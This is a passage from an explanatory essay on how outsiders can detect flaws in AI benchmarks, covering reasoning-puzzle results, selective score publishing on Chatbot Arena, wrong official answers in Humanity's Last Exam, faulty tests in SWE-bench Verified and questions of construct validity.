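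Some later models have done much better at river crossing. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, which newer ones have since overtaken, on nine kinds of puzzle, using a program to check every move. On river crossing, only GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed reliable as the puzzles got harder. The models that broke down included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also tested. The two successes are evidence against a barrier common to all reasoning models, at least at the puzzle sizes tested, though both models still failed at the hardest levels of some other puzzles.

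The text of that paper does not give the number of pairs or the boat size for each level, so a reader cannot apply Efimova's rule. But the program accepts only legal crossings, so any level that a model passed must have a solution, though a level that every model failed might not.

### Publishing the best of many

Critics can also dispute which scores a company chooses to publish. Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

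This is a form of multiple comparisons, and anyone can work out its effect. Suppose two versions are equally good, and luck in the voting puts each version's score either 11 points too high or 11 points too low, with equal probability. The better score of the two is too high three times in four and too low once in four, so on average it is 5.5 points too high. If luck instead follows the usual bell curve, with a standard error of 11 points, the averages are:

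| Equally good versions tested | Average lead of the best, in standard errors | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |

The 11-point figure comes from an experiment in which Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. In a second experiment, they entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. A gap that wide would appear by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, so voters probably preferred one version to the other.

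The gains reported from the paper's simulations contradict each other. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 from testing 20. The best of 20 cannot be worse on average than the best of 10, so at least one figure is wrong. Both are far above the 17 and 21 points that luck alone would produce for 10 and 20 versions, because the simulated versions differed in true quality.

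The Arena's organisers objected that if versions really differ, a company that picks the best one deserves its higher score. They compared the simulation to a complaint that the basketball player Stephen Curry shoots better than the league average. They also said their policy prevents companies from simply reporting the highest score from private testing, because the site publishes a score only for the model the company releases.

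The first point is correct, so the simulated gains reflect both real quality and luck. How much of the luck survives depends on how the site handles votes. Roughly 1,000 votes would give a standard error of 11 points. If the site keeps those private votes and the released model collects 9,000 more, a lucky lead of 22 points shrinks to about 2. The lead disappears if the site discards the private votes. Most of it remains if the site publishes the score before many new votes arrive.

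An outsider can do all these calculations but needs to know the site's rules to choose among them. Judging the complaint about fairness also requires knowing those rules. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. They learned about it partly as insiders, since many work at Cohere, which enters models in the Arena. They also warn that the model on the leaderboard may not be the one the public can use, in which case its score would mislead customers even if luck played no part in it.

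### Wrong answers in an exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that academics and other specialists wrote to test AI models. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI systems for science, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. FutureHouse left out questions with images and had an AI system compare the remaining answers with published research. Human experts then reviewed a sample of 150 answers and judged that 29 per cent conflicted directly with published evidence, 51 per cent had support, and 19 per cent depended on assumptions or interpretation.

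FutureHouse reported a margin of 3.7 percentage points for the 29 per cent figure. For a sample of 150, that is one standard error, so a 95 per cent interval would be about twice as wide, from 22 to 37 per cent. An outsider can make this correction, but it does not help to decide whether a particular answer is wrong.

The official answer to one question, about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second. Chemists expect it would be solid at room temperature and too reactive to count as noble. A reader who knows only that oganesson is in the same column of the periodic table as neon would probably accept the answer.

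Specialists can disagree about such cases. The exam's organisers later arranged their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated that about 18 per cent of the answers were disputed.

### Faulty tests of correct programs

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from real software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and automatic tests then check whether the change works. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024 by having professional programmers remove unsuitable tasks.

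In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop using the benchmark. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one set of tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for, and the other 7 had various problems.

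OpenAI audited tasks on which a model had struggled, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may include more faulty ones.

### What the scores alone could reveal

A model that scores 40 per cent may have failed the rest because the questions are hard or because some of the official answers are wrong. The total score does not distinguish these causes, just as a zero on a river-crossing puzzle does not show whether the puzzle is impossible or only difficult.

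Knowing how the organisers of an exam chose its questions helps an outsider predict errors in it. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models had failed. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and models solve 80 per cent of the 950 sound questions but never match a wrong official answer. Keeping only the questions the models failed leaves 190 sound ones and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5 to 21 per cent. An outsider could therefore have predicted that the exam would have a higher error rate than its question writers usually do, though not how many errors it would contain or which questions would have them.

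Scores on individual questions are more useful. If several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the official one, or if a model solves hard tasks but always fails an apparently easy one, somebody should check the question. The models may all be making the same mistake, though, so someone who knows the subject, such as a chemist or a programmer, still has to decide which answer is right.

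A very high score can also be suspicious. If the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified rejected every solution that followed only the description, a model working that way could not score above 83.6 per cent. To score higher, it would have to guess the hidden requirements or remember the original programmers' solutions. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of those solutions from memory. This critique depends on whether the faulty tasks do reject all such solutions, and it took engineers to discover that this needed checking.

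### Whether a test measures what it names

A test lacks construct validity if it measures something other than the ability in its title, and this can happen even when the test has no errors. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16 per cent of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. About a quarter of the benchmarks relied on questions chosen for convenience, such as those from existing exams.

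One example is an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on it and still make mistakes with awkward numbers. A specialist in educational testing would notice that the questions don't represent mathematics as a whole. Someone who works with language models is more likely to know whether awkward numbers cause the models trouble.

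The Apple dispute also includes some points an outsider can judge and others that need knowledge of the subject. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, rather than a list of all 32,767 moves. The models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that programs for this puzzle are well known and probably in the training data, so writing one is little evidence of reasoning. They also found that giving models the method did not improve their lists of moves.

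A measurement specialist can point out that writing a program and carrying out its steps are different abilities, and ask which one "reasoning" means. Judging whether a model has memorised the program requires knowing how the model was trained. Apple's team relied on such knowledge when they suggested that models handled a 31-move Tower of Hanoi better than an 11-move river crossing because their training included fewer examples of river crossings.

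Measurement specialists can also suggest useful checks, such as whether a model that improves on one test improves on others meant to measure the same ability. Singh and colleagues did this for the Arena by training models on varying amounts of data from the site and testing them on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style requests. As the share of Arena data rose from none to 70 per cent, the models' win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. The Arena's organisers objected that a language model, not people, judges the answers on ArenaHard. Someone trained in measurement would see why a change of judge might matter, but testing whether it does would require human voters and people able to train the models.
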